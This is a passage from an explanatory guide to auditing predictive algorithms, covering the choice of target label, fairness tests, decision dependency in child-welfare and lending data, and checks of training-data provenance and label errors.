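To measure how the disparity affected who was selected, the researchers simulated replacing a healthier white patient just above the 97th-percentile cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, repeating this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, which the abstract of *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* reports as the effect of remedying the disparity.

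People sometimes misread that figure. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced the whole rise. But the researchers made the swaps using patients' recorded illnesses, which a model can only predict. When they actually changed the label, the effect was smaller. They trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, each with a different label, and tested them on the rest:

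| Label | Share of all costs incurred by the top 3% of patients | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Number of chronic conditions that flare up | 12.1% | 26.7% |

A hospital that switched from the first label to the third would nearly double the Black share of its highest-risk group, though that group would account for less of the hospital's spending. An auditor may be able to compare labels with much less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a measure called AEquity. Its developers report that a sample of 1,024 patients was large enough to identify the least biased of the same three kinds of label, although earlier research had already suggested which one it was.

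The researchers took their findings to the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 insured patients. According to Autor's slides, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training process but changed the label to an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product.

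Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues call cost a reasonable target to predict, since the programme exists partly to save money. A hospital that openly wanted only to cut its bills could defend that choice. But the researchers note that such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on things like primary care. Avoidable cost may therefore be the better label even for the hospital's budget. As with the pass mark, the auditor should agree on the purpose with the organisation before anyone sees results.

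An auditor who has scores and later outcomes can use the same method elsewhere. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* recommends a chart with score bins on the horizontal axis and a measure of the ideal target on the vertical axis. The auditor plots each group's average in each bin, with 95% confidence intervals, runs a statistical test at the cutoff score for getting help, and then redraws the chart with other measures of the ideal target. For the sales job, one measure might be how many customers each employee kept after two years. If women kept more customers than men with the same score, the score undervalues women. The company has this measure only for people it hired, which is an example of decision dependency.

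If the chart shows a gap, the playbook advises retraining the model on a label closer to the ideal target. If no such label exists, the organisation can collect better data, and if that fails, it can stop using the model.

### Testing against a forbidden outcome

Coston's test checks whether a model predicts reasonable measures of success better than it predicts something it shouldn't, such as race, rather than how well it predicts the ideal target. A model can pass even if its predictions correlate with race, since past inequality may have produced the correlation.

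The auditor needs the model's score for each person and records of the outcomes, each coded as yes or no. The test then runs as follows:

1. Before looking at any results, choose the permitted outcomes, the forbidden outcome and the significance level, such as 5%.
2. Set aside part of the data and use it to convert the score into a probability of each outcome. Coston does this with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to each outcome separately.
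3. For every person in the remaining data, calculate the loss on each outcome, meaning how far the probability was from what happened.
4. Compare the losses. With one permitted outcome, subtract its loss from the loss on the forbidden outcome for each person, and test whether the differences tend to be above zero. With several, rank the losses within each person and test whether the forbidden outcome tends to rank worse than it would by chance.

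For example, suppose the score implies a 70% chance that a student gets above-median grades, and she does. The squared-error loss on grades is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If the same score implies a 55% chance that the student is male, the loss on gender is (0 − 0.55)² ≈ 0.30. The loss on grades is 0.21 lower, so the model predicts this student's grades better than her gender.

In Coston's test, passing counts as evidence because the auditor starts by assuming that the model is bad, meaning that it predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as a permitted one. The model passes only if the data would be very unlikely under that assumption. At a 5% significance level, a bad model should pass no more than about one time in twenty. The significance level doesn't limit how often a good model fails to pass, which may happen simply because the sample is too small. Coston therefore treats a failure to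 pass as inconclusive and recommends gathering more data first. If the model still doesn't pass, she advises reconsidering the choice of target before adjusting the model.

Coston tried the test on a dataset of US law students. The model used admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for only 2.4%. It failed for race, coded as white or non-white, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. A second model, trained to make race hard to recover from its predictions, also failed.

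The race result is less informative than it looks, because 93% of the students in the data were white. If the scores were random numbers, calibration would give every student a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Log loss, the measure behind these rankings, would then be 0.07 for every white student on race and 0.69 for every student on first-year grades, so random numbers would appear to predict race better than grades. Coston says that calibrating each outcome separately prevents differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, but it doesn't prevent this distortion. The same effect can also make a model look better than it is, since a permitted outcome that nearly everyone shares is easy to predict.

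An auditor can check for this by shuffling the scores among the students and running the test again. If the result stays the same, it reflects base rates and not the model. The auditor can also use AUROC, which does not depend on base rates. For race, this is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen white student above a randomly chosen non-white one. Coston reports an AUROC of 0.89 for race, 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.50 for gender, so the first model's scores separate students by race much better than by grades. Her concern about race is justified, but the AUROC is better evidence for it than the test.

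Coston also applied the test to COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, with re-arrest as the permitted outcome. The *p*-value for race was 0.0255, just above the 0.025 threshold she used because she was running two tests. A slightly larger sample might have changed the result. Even a clear pass would not have shown that re-arrest is a good measure of reoffending, which is a question of convergent validity.

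### Whether to build the model at all

A model can have excellent construct validity, meaning that it predicts exactly what its owner wants it to predict, and still serve a bad purpose. Passi and Barocas describe how some US colleges predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A college might gain $240,000 over four years by splitting a $20,000 scholarship for one poor student into four smaller ones for wealthier students, who will pay the rest of the tuition.

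Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its goal may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to establish who set the goal, what alternatives the institution considered and what would happen without the system. They also want audits to cover who controls the system, who benefits from it, who bears its errors and who can challenge its decisions.

Their main example, the health-care algorithm, only partly supports their complaint. The researchers started years after the manufacturer had chosen its target, and they still caught the mistake because the target conflicted with the programme's stated purpose. The complaint is stronger where the purpose itself is the problem, as it may be with the scholarships. An auditor has no special authority to overrule a college's goals, but can report who chose them and whom they disadvantage, so that trustees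 or regulators can decide.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, go further and argue that organisations should not build some of these models unless they can first justify them. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. For example, a college does this if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions, but not if it trains a model to copy its admissions officers' past decisions, because that model predicts no future outcome. The sales-job model fits the definition because it predicts ratings that applicants have yet to receive.

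Wang and colleagues raise seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The target may not match what the decision-maker cares about.
- The people in the training data may differ from those the model will score.
- Some social outcomes may be impossible to predict accurately.
- Technical fixes may not remove differences in performance between groups.
- A proper appeals process uses up much of the money that automation saves.
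- People change their behaviour to get better scores.

Better labels address only the second objection, and the first is perhaps the most fundamental. A forecast is all you need to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because the umbrella won't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues say they found no real policy problem this simple. In the health-care case, the hospital wants to help the patients who would benefit most from a nurse's attention, and these may not be the sickest. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues acknowledge that health systems just assume the sickest patients benefit most. The retrained model therefore still predicts need, not benefit. To measure benefit, the hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme, ideally by assigning some places at random.

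Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight consequential applications and found "concrete or partial evidence" that every objection applied to all eight. The pattern is striking, but they chose the cases themselves, and "partial" evidence can be weak. They also illustrate the argument with an invented state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of accident risk. Because accidents are rare, the developers use speeding violations as the target, and the training data include no one under 16. The example illustrates how the problems could combine but is not evidence of how often they do.

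On the project's website, Wang and colleagues call any such application "illegitimate by default" unless the developer explains how it avoids these flaws. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they make the broader claim that the concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms". Putting the burden of proof on the developer seems reasonable for decisions about jail, jobs or medical care, where the developer has the data and the people affected don't. An auditor can do this without accepting the broader claim, by asking the developer for evidence on each of the seven points and recording where there is none.

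### Comparing the model with people

Defenders of these systems can reply that people have the same faults. If the company drops its hiring model, recruiters will choose the applicants, and they may have an equally vague idea of a good employee and prejudices of their own. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and biased. But the auditor can test whether a particular model does better than particular people.

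For a fair test, the model and the recruiters should choose the same number of candidates from the same pool, and the auditor should judge both by a measure of the ideal target. If the auditor judges them by how well they predict managers' ratings, the model has an advantage because it learned from those ratings. The recruiters should also work without seeing the model's scores. The most reliable design is a trial in which the company interviews the model's top fifty candidates for some vacancies, chosen at random, and the recruiters' top fifty for the rest. The auditor then compares whom each method selected and how well the people hired did the job, measured for instance by how many customers they kept.

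When a trial isn't possible, the auditor can use past decisions. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the patients who entered the care programme, after doctors had considered the scores, with simulated alternatives. The enrolled patients were 19.2% Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%, and picking those with the worst predicted health overall, regardless of their original scores, would have given 29.2%.

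The doctors did little to correct the algorithm's bias, and a model with a better label would have done more. The comparison is therefore good evidence against relying on doctors to fix a biased score. But it doesn't show how they would have chosen without a score, because they had the algorithm's scores and because factors such as which clinic a patient attended also affected enrolment. To find that out, the auditor would need enrolment records from before the hospital adopted the algorithm, or from a similar hospital that never did.

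The auditor should also include a simple written rule in the comparison. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that well-designed formulas, simple enough to work out by hand, were about as accurate as machine learning models on a range of tasks. If a rule based on three or four facts does as well as the hiring model, the recruiters' failings are a reason to adopt the rule rather than the model, because applicants could read and challenge the rule.

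## Checking how past decisions shaped the recorded outcomes

A label that measures the right thing can still mislead if someone acted on the case before the outcome occurred. If doctors treat a patient early and she recovers, her record shows a recovery, and a model trained on many such records learns that patients like her are at low risk. The records don't show what would have happened without the treatment. Researchers call this effect of past decisions on recorded outcomes decision dependency.

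Checking how past decisions shaped the recorded outcomes matters most when people use predictions to decide whom to help, because they need to know who would do badly without help. Some models don't need this check. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates targets that depend on decisions from targets that don't. The nutritional content of a meal, for instance, stays the same whatever anyone decides. An auditor can therefore start by asking whether the decision the model informs could have changed the outcome it predicts.

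### Two different risks

Suppose a child-welfare agency wants a model to find the families in which a child is most likely to come to harm. Its past records cover two groups of families:

| Group | Share that received services | Harm with services | Harm without services | Harm in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 30% | 28% |

The last column is an average of the two before it, weighted by the share of families who received services. For group A it is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%, and for group B it is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%. A model trained on these records will rank group B as riskier, even though group A's risk without services is ten percentage points higher. If the agency followed the model and moved 100 service places from A to B, it would prevent about 20 cases of harm in B and allow about 30 in A. As with other badly chosen targets,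 a test on held-out records would not reveal the mistake.

Let *X* be a family's recorded features and *Y* the recorded outcome, with 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. Let *T* be 1 if the family received services and 0 if it didn't. *Y*(0) is the outcome the family would have had without services. The model in the example estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the expected recorded outcome, but the agency needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without services.

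The expected recorded outcome also changes whenever the agency changes its decisions. If it cut the share of group A that receives services from half to a quarter, recorded harm there would rise from 25% to 32.5%, even though the families were no different. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that introducing a predictive model is a change of policy, because it alters decisions and, through them, outcomes. Using a model of E[*Y* | *X*] can therefore make its predictions wrong.

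### Estimating the risk without intervention

Nobody can observe *Y*(0) for a family that received services. The agency can estimate it from similar families that didn't:

E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y*(0) | *X*, *T* = 0] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0]

The first equals sign replaces all families that have features *X* with those that also went without services. The second replaces their hypothetical outcome without services with the outcome in their records. In the example, the right-hand side is 40% for group A and 30% for group B, which puts the groups in the correct order.

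*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) gives the assumptions this derivation needs. Consistency, which justifies the second equals sign, means that the recorded outcome of a family without services really is its outcome without services. This could fail if some "untreated" families got similar help from a charity. The derivation also requires that one family's services don't affect another family's outcome.

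Ignorability justifies the first equals sign. It means that among families with the same recorded features, those that received services and those that didn't had the same underlying risk. This is the assumption most likely to fail, because a worker may hear something on the phone and not record it. If workers gave services to the group A families that sounded worse, the untreated ones were safer than average, and the 40% estimate is too low. We can't check this from the records, because they contain no *Y*(0) for the treated families.

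Overlap means that some families of every kind went without services. If an agency investigates every report of an infant with broken bones, it has no record of what happens when it doesn't investigate. The model will still produce a number for such a case, but only by extrapolating from other kinds of case.

The simplest way to apply the formula is to train the model only on untreated cases. Builders can also train on all cases with the decision as an input, then set that input to "no services" for each prediction. Or they can weight each untreated case by one over the probability that a case like it goes untreated. In group A, 50 of 100 families went without services, so each of those 50 counts as 1/0.5 = 2 families. Of the 50, 20 came to harm, so the weighted estimate is 40 in 100.

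### Child-welfare screening

Child-welfare agencies in the United States receive more than 4.1 million calls a year about abuse and neglect. For each call, a worker decides whether to "screen in" the case, which means opening an investigation that may lead to services. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) studied models for this decision using over 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Each call had more than 1,000 features, including the allegations, the worker's own ratings of risk and danger, and the criminal-justice and behavioural-health histories of the people involved.

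The outcome was whether anyone reported the child again within six months. Earlier work instead predicted whether the agency would place the child outside the home. Placement outcomes exist only for cases the agency investigated, so they can't show what the risk would be without an investigation.

The researchers trained one model on all the calls and another on the screened-out calls alone, and compared them in three ways. Judged against all the recorded outcomes, the all-calls model looked better. Judged on screened-out calls, the two looked equally good. The researchers preferred a "doubly robust" evaluation, which estimates the outcome without investigation for every call:

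*s*₀(*X*) + [(1 − *T*) / (1 − π(*X*))] × (*Y* − *s*₀(*X*))

Here *s*₀(*X*) is a model's prediction of the risk without investigation, and π(*X*) is the estimated probability that workers investigate such a call. For investigated calls, the second term is zero. For the rest, it adds the prediction's error, weighted to also represent similar calls that workers did investigate. Suppose the prediction for group A in the earlier example were 30% instead of 40%. Among 100 families, the 50 untreated ones would have 20 cases of harm, but the model would have predicted 15. Doubling the excess of 5 adds 10 cases per 100 families, which raises the average from 30% to 40%. The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the prediction or the probability is right.

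By this measure, the model trained on screened-out calls was better, and the all-calls model underestimated risk. The method also came closest to the truth in a simulation of 100,000 cases, where the researchers knew every outcome with and without treatment. But they designed the simulation to satisfy ignorability. On the real calls, the evaluation and the model it rated better both assume ignorability, so information missing from the records could distort both in the same direction.

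Social workers' later decisions provide a more independent check. After an investigation, workers offer services to some families and remove some children from home. If they judge risk competently, the removed children should have the highest scores and the screened-out children the lowest. The all-calls model instead rated more cases high-risk among the screened-out children than in any other group. If the county had used this model to screen in half of all calls, roughly the county's actual rate, the model would have screened out nearly 50% of the children whom workers later removed. The other model would have screened out 27%.

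The all-calls model predicted removal with an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the alternative model had an AUROC of 0.62. This is good evidence that the all-calls model was the wrong one to use, but weaker evidence that the alternative was good enough, since 0.62 is a modest score. It also does not settle the question of construct validity, because a new report to the hotline is not the same as harm.

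Decision dependency can also distort a fairness test. Coston and colleagues imagine a school that uses a model to predict who will fail an exam without tutoring. Only boys attend the tutoring, because it clashes with girls' sports practice, and all who attend pass. Suppose 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without a tutor, the model identifies all of them correctly, and 20 of the boys it flagged get tutoring. The model had flagged 20 of the 80 boys who pass, so its false-alarm rate appears to be 25% for boys and zero for girls. An auditor who relied on the recorded results would wrongly conclude that the model is biased against boys.

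Recorded outcomes in the hotline data similarly made the model trained on screened-out calls look poorly calibrated by race, because workers were more likely to investigate cases involving Black families and the investigations reduced risk. The model was well calibrated under the doubly robust evaluation. Coston and colleagues also found that adjusting a model to equalise a standard fairness measure can widen the gap in outcomes without intervention, so an auditor should check whether past decisions affected the recorded outcomes before recommending such an adjustment.

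### Outcomes that nobody sees

Unlike the agency, which learns whether someone reports a screened-out child again, a bank never learns whether a person it refused would have repaid the loan. Guerdan and colleagues list this problem, known as "selective labels", separately from the effects of interventions, though both arise because people see only the outcome of the option they chose.

The derivation above still applies in principle, with approved borrowers in place of untreated families, but overlap often fails badly. If the bank refuses everyone with a credit score below 600, it has no repayment records for them. Ignorability is doubtful too. In the sales-job example, applicants whom the company hired despite low test scores probably impressed the recruiters in some other way. Their later ratings may make low scores look harmless, even though the same scores would be a warning sign in applicants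 who had not impressed the recruiters.

An auditor should first check how the dataset codes outcomes that past decisions made impossible. For example, a defendant in jail can't miss a court date, and an applicant who was refused a loan can't default on it. If the builders entered "no" for these outcomes instead of leaving them blank, the model will learn that the people judges and lenders considered riskiest are the safest. The auditor can find this error in a few minutes by cross-tabulating decisions against outcomes.

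The auditor can then calculate how much the missing outcomes could change the results. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. The default rate for all applicants would be 3% if none of the other 400 would have defaulted, and 43% if all of them would have. This range is wide, but it requires no assumptions about the refused applicants. Narrowing it requires evidence from outside the approved loans.

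The bank can get the most reliable evidence by lending to a random sample of the refused applicants. If it lends to 100 of the 400 and 20 default, the auditor can estimate a default rate of 20% among the refused, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 28%. The estimate for all applicants is then 11%. The bank will lose money on some of these loans, but it can limit the loss by keeping the loans small.

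Where a trial isn't possible, comparing loan officers may help. Suppose the bank assigns applications to officers at random. A strict officer approves 60 of 100 applicants, of whom 3 default, and a lenient one approves 80 of 100, of whom 7 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the extra 20 borrowers account for 4 defaults, which is again 20%. The auditor learns nothing from this about the 20 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused.

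Credit analysts use the outcomes of approved borrowers to fill in the missing outcomes of refused applicants, a practice known as reject inference. Unless they add outside data, such as records of loans those applicants got from other lenders, they are assuming that refused and approved people with the same recorded features behave alike. Coston and colleagues cite lending research that found that fairness corrections fail to produce parity when the training data leave out refused applicants.

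### When an AI writes the analysis

Many analysts now ask a language model to write their prediction code, so the AI may choose the target. Zhang and Coston tested how well 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic handle decision dependency. They evaluated six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In each request, they described a dataset, included ten sample rows and asked for code to predict an outcome.

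The three settings were child-welfare screening, enrolment in a health-care programme and enrolment in job training. In each, the correct target was the expected outcome without the intervention: a new report to the hotline, the cost of care, or earnings. Zhang and Coston varied the guidance in the prompt across seven conditions and sent each version to each model 30 times. They counted a response as correct if its code used a suitable procedure, such as training only on untreated cases. These are the percentages of correct responses:

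| Guidance added to the request | Child welfare: older / newer models | Health care: older / newer | Job training: older / newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 23 | 0 / 2 | 20 / 78 |
| How the decision may affect outcomes | 51 / 100 | 57 / 99 | 51 / 99 |
| The same, with a brief mention of the target | 56 / 99 | 67 / 99 | 79 / 100 |
| The same, with a fuller definition of the target | 68 / 100 | 72 / 99 | 78 / 100 |
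| Target in symbols, and ignorability | 93 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
| Instruction to train on untreated cases | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Target, assumption and procedure | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 |

The newer models can clearly use the method, but they often don't without guidance. In child welfare, Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 24 of 30 unguided responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in only 7. Zhang and Coston suspect that even the best results, on job training, depended on familiarity with the dataset, which is famous in research on cause and effect.

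The test without guidance was somewhat harsh. The request in the child-welfare prompt was for a model of new reports, so code that predicted the recorded outcome fulfilled it. But the prompt also included two details that would have alerted a careful analyst: the predictions would inform screening decisions, and screened-in families received services. The health-care figure may sound worse than it is, because only about 0.9% of patients in that dataset had entered the programme. The two targets should therefore be nearly equal, except for any kinds of patient who enrolled at a much higher rate. In the child-welfare data, by contrast, workers had screened in about half the cases.

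Reading the AI's explanation is not enough to tell whether its code is right. Without guidance, the newer models explained the problem with recorded outcomes but failed to address it in the code in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of health-care responses and 14% of job-training responses. Of the 86 such responses in child welfare, 63 warned the user that the code did not estimate outcomes without intervention. An analyst who ran the code without reading the warning would still get the wrong model.

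Responses with correct code often left out the assumptions behind it. When the prompt told the models to train on untreated cases, only 2% of the older models' correct responses and 21% of the newer models' included even one assumption behind the method. Zhang and Coston did not run any of the code, and they used Claude Opus 4.8, one of the six older models in the test, to grade all the responses. But in the main check of the newer models, the grader and a human author agreed on whether the code was correct for 104 of 105 responses.

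Some evidence suggests that human analysts defer to the AI on this kind of choice, so they may not catch such errors. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference (*Who’s Aligned to Whom?*). The participants worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, 2026). They had to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. One of their decisions was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

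For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, without the participants' knowledge. They followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Zhang and Coston report a figure of 92% for the choice of outcome measure. The trial shows that the agent's preference can decide what an analysis measures, but it doesn't show that experts would accept a wrong target, because both options were reasonable.

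The participants' accounts were poor evidence of this influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An auditor who suspects that an AI chose the target should therefore ask for the saved prompts and responses as well as an interview. The code shows which column is the outcome, which records the model trained on, how it weighted them and how it treats the past decision when making predictions.

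### What to ask for

The auditor needs a log of past decisions that covers everyone the organisation considered, including those it refused or left alone. For each case, the log should give the date, the decision, who made it and what that person knew at the time. It should also record which services people received, since some families may have declined an offer. Dates let the auditor remove features that staff recorded after the decision, such as the findings of an investigation. The dates may also reveal useful accidents, such as a week when staff shortages forced the agency to screen out calls it would normally have investigated. The outcomes of those calls offer a partial check on ignorability.

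The auditor can use the log to check overlap by estimating each case's probability of receiving the intervention and counting how many similar cases went without it. Suppose 196 of 200 families with a certain history received services. The estimate of their risk without services is then based on four families, each representing 50, and one more case of harm among the four would raise it by 25 percentage points. Coston and colleagues suggest filtering out cases in which the decision is nearly certain, because workers already know what to do. That is reasonable for an evaluation, but the auditor should report which cases were excluded, and the organisation shouldn't rely on the model's scores for them.

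Finally, the auditor should ask for a sensitivity analysis, which works out how badly ignorability would have to fail to change the conclusion. In the example of the two groups, no one knows how the treated families would have fared without services. Group A's overall risk would match group B's 30% only if its treated families had a risk of 20% without services, half that of its untreated families. That would mean workers had been giving services to the safer families. If workers usually chose the families in most danger, judging by the log and interviews, the auditor can be fairly confident that group A is riskier, though not that its risk is exactly 40%.

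## Checking where the training data came from, whom it covers and how accurate it is

A model's risk estimates are only as good as the records it was trained on. Hospitals record diagnoses to get paid by insurers, banks record repayments to chase late ones, and benefit offices record claims to process them. Training a model on these records uses them for a purpose they weren't collected for. They may leave out people the model will score, carry wrong labels or contain facts that staff learned only after the decision.

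To check for these problems, an auditor needs the original records, the time when staff entered each value and a description of the people the system will serve. Auditors need different methods for datasets scraped from the web, because nobody can trace billions of pages one at a time.

### Tracing records to their source

The documented origin, licence and processing history of data is called its provenance. If the dataset has a datasheet, the auditor can start there. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a document on its operating characteristics and test results. Their datasheet covers why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and how they distribute and maintain it. These are some of the most useful questions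 for an auditor:

- If the dataset is a sample, what is it a sample of, and how did the creators check that it is representative?
- What is missing from individual records, and why?
- When did the events happen, and when did someone collect the data about them?
- Did the people in the data know about the collection, and did they consent?
- Did the creators keep the raw data?

Without the raw data, the auditor can't check how it was cleaned. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet is not meant as proof of what a dataset contains, so the auditor should treat it as a set of claims to test. According to *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), the documentation of public datasets is most complete on what the data are for and least complete on how the creators collected and processed them. A datasheet may therefore lack the information the auditor most needs.

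The auditor can fill some of these gaps by tracing records in both directions. Suppose a benefit agency exported 100,000 claims, but only 80,000 reached the training set. The auditor picks 50 rows at random and follows each one back through every processing step to the original form to check whether any values were changed. Then the auditor picks 50 original forms and follows them forward to check whether any claims disappeared. Counting the rows after each step shows which steps removed the other 20,000. A script that deletes every claim without a postcode, for example, could remove most of the homeless claimants.

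Knowing why records were originally made helps an auditor predict their errors. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a 2025 guide to hospital data, explains that coders usually assign diagnosis codes for reimbursement, after the patient has left. They may code too little or too much, or record a disease that doctors considered but never confirmed. For emergency patients, they may code only the complaint that brought them in. Coding systems also change. For example, a code for COVID-19 was introduced in 2020. An auditor can plot how often each label occurs by month and by site, and ask staff to explain any jump.

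### Comparing the data with the people the system will serve

Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, ask whether the training data represent the population in which the model will operate. To answer this, the auditor needs a second source that describes the population, such as a census if a public service will use the model, or a list of recent applicants if a lender will.

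It isn't enough to compare one characteristic at a time. Suppose half of a hospital's future patients are women and a fifth are Black, in the same proportion among women and men. A training set of 1,000 patients might look like this:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20 (expected 100) | 180 (expected 100) | 200 |
| White | 480 (expected 400) | 320 (expected 400) | 800 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

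The totals match the population exactly, but the dataset has only a fifth of the Black women it should have.

A group can also make up the right share of the dataset and still be too small to test. If the model gets 2 of 20 people in a group wrong, its measured error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Combining characteristics makes the groups even smaller. Five age bands, two sexes, six ethnic groups and two disability categories give 120 combinations, so a dataset of 1,000 records would have an average of about eight people in each. The auditor should choose the combinations that matter most before seeing any results, and report the rest as untested.

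People can be in the dataset and still be poorly described. The checklist also covers whether staff measured the inputs and the target in the same way for everyone, and whether values are missing more often for some groups. Lenders, for example, hold less data on people with short credit histories, so their predictions for these people are less precise. The auditor can calculate the share of missing values for each feature and group, then find out how the builders filled them in. If they used the average income, the model will treat people in a group with many missing values as having more similar incomes than they do.

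People who never used the service are harder to find. A bank's log includes the applicants it refused, but not people who never applied. Suppose a survey finds that 10,000 people in a city are entitled to a benefit, 2,000 of whom speak little English. If 80% of the fluent speakers and 30% of the others have claimed it, the agency has records for 6,400 fluent speakers and 600 of the others. Comparing the training data with past claimants would not reveal this gap, because the same people are missing from both. The auditor can look for them in surveys, in the records of another service such as schools, or through local organisations. These sources may show how many people are missing and who they are, but usually not what their outcomes would have been.

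Wang, Landers and colleagues applied their checklist to four common models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Whether a patient returns depends partly on insurance and access to a hospital, so a patient who needs care but can't get it looks like a success. The researchers found no validation study of these models that compared performance for Black and white patients. They identified ways the models could be biased but did not measure the bias, so a hospital that uses one of the models would still have to test it for bias.

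### Measuring label errors

To find out how often the labels are wrong, the auditor has people relabel a sample of records. The procedure below draws on one that Farahat designed for AI-written labels in *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), but it also works for labels written by people.

1. Write down the rule for assigning each label, including the difficult cases.
2. Divide the records by group and by existing label, and pick some at random from each division.
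3. Hide the existing label, the model's output and any outcome that the analysis will later compare with the label.
4. Have two readers label each record independently and quote the passage that decided it.
5. Settle disagreements by the written rule. If a record doesn't contain the answer, mark it as undetermined, and calculate the results with such cases counted each way.
6. Weight the results by how many records each one in the sample represents.

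Hiding the outcome from readers takes some effort, but seeing it may influence them without their realising. In Farahat's study of job postings, the relationship between pay and being classified as remote was about three times as steep when the reader could see the salary as when it was hidden, though the evidence for this difference was only suggestive.

The sample size depends on what the auditor wants to say. If the readers find no errors in *n* records, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. No errors in 300 records therefore puts the limit near 1%, while no errors in 50 leaves it near 6%. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *d*, the auditor needs about this many records:

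*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

An auditor needs about 1,800 records to estimate an error rate of 5% to within one percentage point, and about 460 to estimate it to within two. These figures apply to each group separately. With 300 records from each of two groups and error rates of 5% and 8%, the margin on the three-point difference is about four points, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the difference was real.

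Two readers who each check 1,800 records at five minutes a record would need 300 hours in total. Farahat recommends a pilot of 150 to 300 records, which will often show where the errors are and where to spend the remaining hours.

The auditor should also record the direction of each error. Suppose a benefit agency labels claims as overpaid or not, and the readers disagree with 30 of 600 labels in each of two groups. Among people who applied in English, 25 of the 30 errors are overpayments that staff missed. Among people who applied through an interpreter, 25 of the 30 are correct payments that staff labeled as overpaid. Both groups have an error rate of 5%, but the recorded overpayment rate is about 3 points too low for the English group and about 3 points too high for the interpreter group. A model trained on these labels will learn a difference of nearly 7 points that doesn't exist.

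Agreement between the readers can also look better than it is. If each reader marks 5% of records as positive, they will agree on about 90% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these readers agree on 95% of records, kappa is only about 0.5, which suggests that the rule is unclear or the records are ambiguous. Even high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because readers can share a prejudice.

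Auditors can sometimes check data against a measurement instead of having people read the records. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* compares diagnosis codes with laboratory results for seven conditions, including anaemia and acute kidney injury, in three groups of hospital admissions. An auditor can make this comparison for every admission with a test result instead of a few hundred, but it leaves out patients who weren't tested.

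### When an AI wrote the labels

Many organisations now use language models to label their records. A common way to check these labels is to read a sample of the records the model flagged and calculate its precision, the share it flagged correctly. Farahat shows that this check can be badly misleading.

Farahat used Qwen-2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to identify which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings were for fully remote jobs, then estimated how much more those jobs paid than comparable on-site jobs. About 95% of the postings that the model flagged were remote according to their text. But the pay gap estimated from the model's labels was about 9%, nearly 40% lower than the corrected estimate of about 15%.

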